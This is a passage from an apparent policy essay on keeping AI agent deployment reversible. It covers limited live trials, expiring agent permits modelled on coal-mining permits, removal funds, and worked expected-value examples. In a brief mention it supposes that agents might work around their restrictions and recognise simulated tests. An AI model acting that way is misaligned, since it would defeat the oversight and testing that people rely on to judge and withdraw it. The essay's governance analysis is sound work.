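It would reveal much less about how other people respond to an agent. Gans thinks laboratory tests can find a technology's direct effects but not how behaviour changes once many people use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. The bakery's suppliers might discover that the agent always chooses the lowest price and start sending worse flour. Criminals would have more reason to attack a system that can make payments.

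A good record as a predictor is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave. Months of accurate forecasts would give the bakery little idea whether an agent would work around its restrictions. The bakery would learn more by testing agents in a simulation, although they may recognise the test, as they may with drills.

It seems sensible to use the predictor until the buyer stops finding new kinds of mistakes, and then run a small live trial. The buyer could give a few agents a low spending limit and permission to do only things that staff can reverse. Relying on the predictor for much longer would mean giving up benefits without learning much more about agents.

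Many companies already use agents, so they can no longer start with predictors, but a predictor could still be useful as a replacement. Gans warns that by the time harm appears, the dominant kind of AI may be so far developed that nobody can easily switch to another. He therefore favours supporting several kinds of AI even if one dominates the market. Funding predictors now could make it easier to withdraw agents later.

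### Permits that expire and money set aside for removal

In a commentary, Gans (2024) also called for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by reforming institutions and infrastructure. A government could start with permits that expire and funds that pay for removal. Their effect on *q* is unknown, because there is no record of how either works for agents.

American coal mining has used both expiring permits and clean-up bonds for decades. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a permit usually lasts no more than five years. The company must also provide a bond large enough for the authorities to restore the land if the company doesn't. But anyone who opposes a renewal has to prove their case, so the expiry date puts little pressure on the company. Some states also let large companies guarantee their own clean-up costs. Several of these companies, including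 Peabody, were relying on such guarantees when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

#### Expiring permits

A permit for an agent could be tied to its credentials, which would expire on a fixed date unless a regulator renewed them. To renew them, the operator might have to report incidents, list the agent's copies and connections, and show that it had recently managed for a day without the agent. The operator would have to justify continuing, and the agent would stop if nobody made a decision. That should help when officials are reluctant to act or when users have become attached to a system.

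The main danger is that a slow regulator could accidentally cut off a hospital from its agents. The regulator should therefore stagger renewal dates and give essential services a short extension. Very short permits would also discourage operators from investing in agents that turn out to be safe. And if thousands of organisations came to depend on agents, the regulator might start renewing every permit without much thought, so that the expiry date would constrain them no more than it does coal mines.

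#### Removal funds

The United States created its fund for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment only after carriers had installed the equipment, and for years the fund was far too small. A fund for removing agents would collect the money before deployment and return it if it wasn't needed. An outside body should hold the money so that it is still available if the operator goes bankrupt.

In the worked example, suppose a fund would raise *q* from 0.85 to 0.95 because operators could afford to remove agents promptly. The value of deploying now would rise from 83.3 to 93.1. The calculation already includes the withdrawal cost of 20, so the only extra cost is the interest lost by tying that money up, which is 1 for the year at 5 per cent. Deploying now would then be worth 92.1, slightly more than the 90 from waiting, whereas without the fund the government should have waited.

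The deposit would have to grow as more systems are connected. In the earlier example of lock-in, the bakery chain had 12 connected systems by its third year. A thirteenth would add €4,000 for reconnecting it and €12,000 for retesting it with the others. If the chain had to deposit that €16,000 before connecting the thirteenth system, the manager would see the cost of lock-in while it was still easy to avoid.

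Acemoglu and Lensman's tax could give operators a similar incentive. It rises in proportion to the probability that a sector can't switch back. If a government set the tax separately for each operator, an operator that halved its own probability of being unable to switch back would halve its tax. This probability is hard to measure, but a rehearsed withdrawal would give a rough indication.

#### Waiting to improve the way out

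These measures take time to set up, so the government has a reason to wait even if it learns nothing about the agents in the meantime. Suppose *q* is 0.5 today and would be 0.9 after a year of preparation, and that preparing delays the whole schedule, including the trial year, by a year. Deploying now is worth 49, while deploying a year later is worth 88.2, or about 84 after discounting at 5 per cent. The delay is worthwhile as long as the government uses the year to prepare.

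Money and deadlines can't raise *q* much for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. In the worked example, if *q* is close to 0, deploying now is worth almost nothing, while waiting is worth 90 if tests would reveal the danger. A developer planning to publish a model's weights therefore has more reason to test first than one offering the same model as a hosted service.
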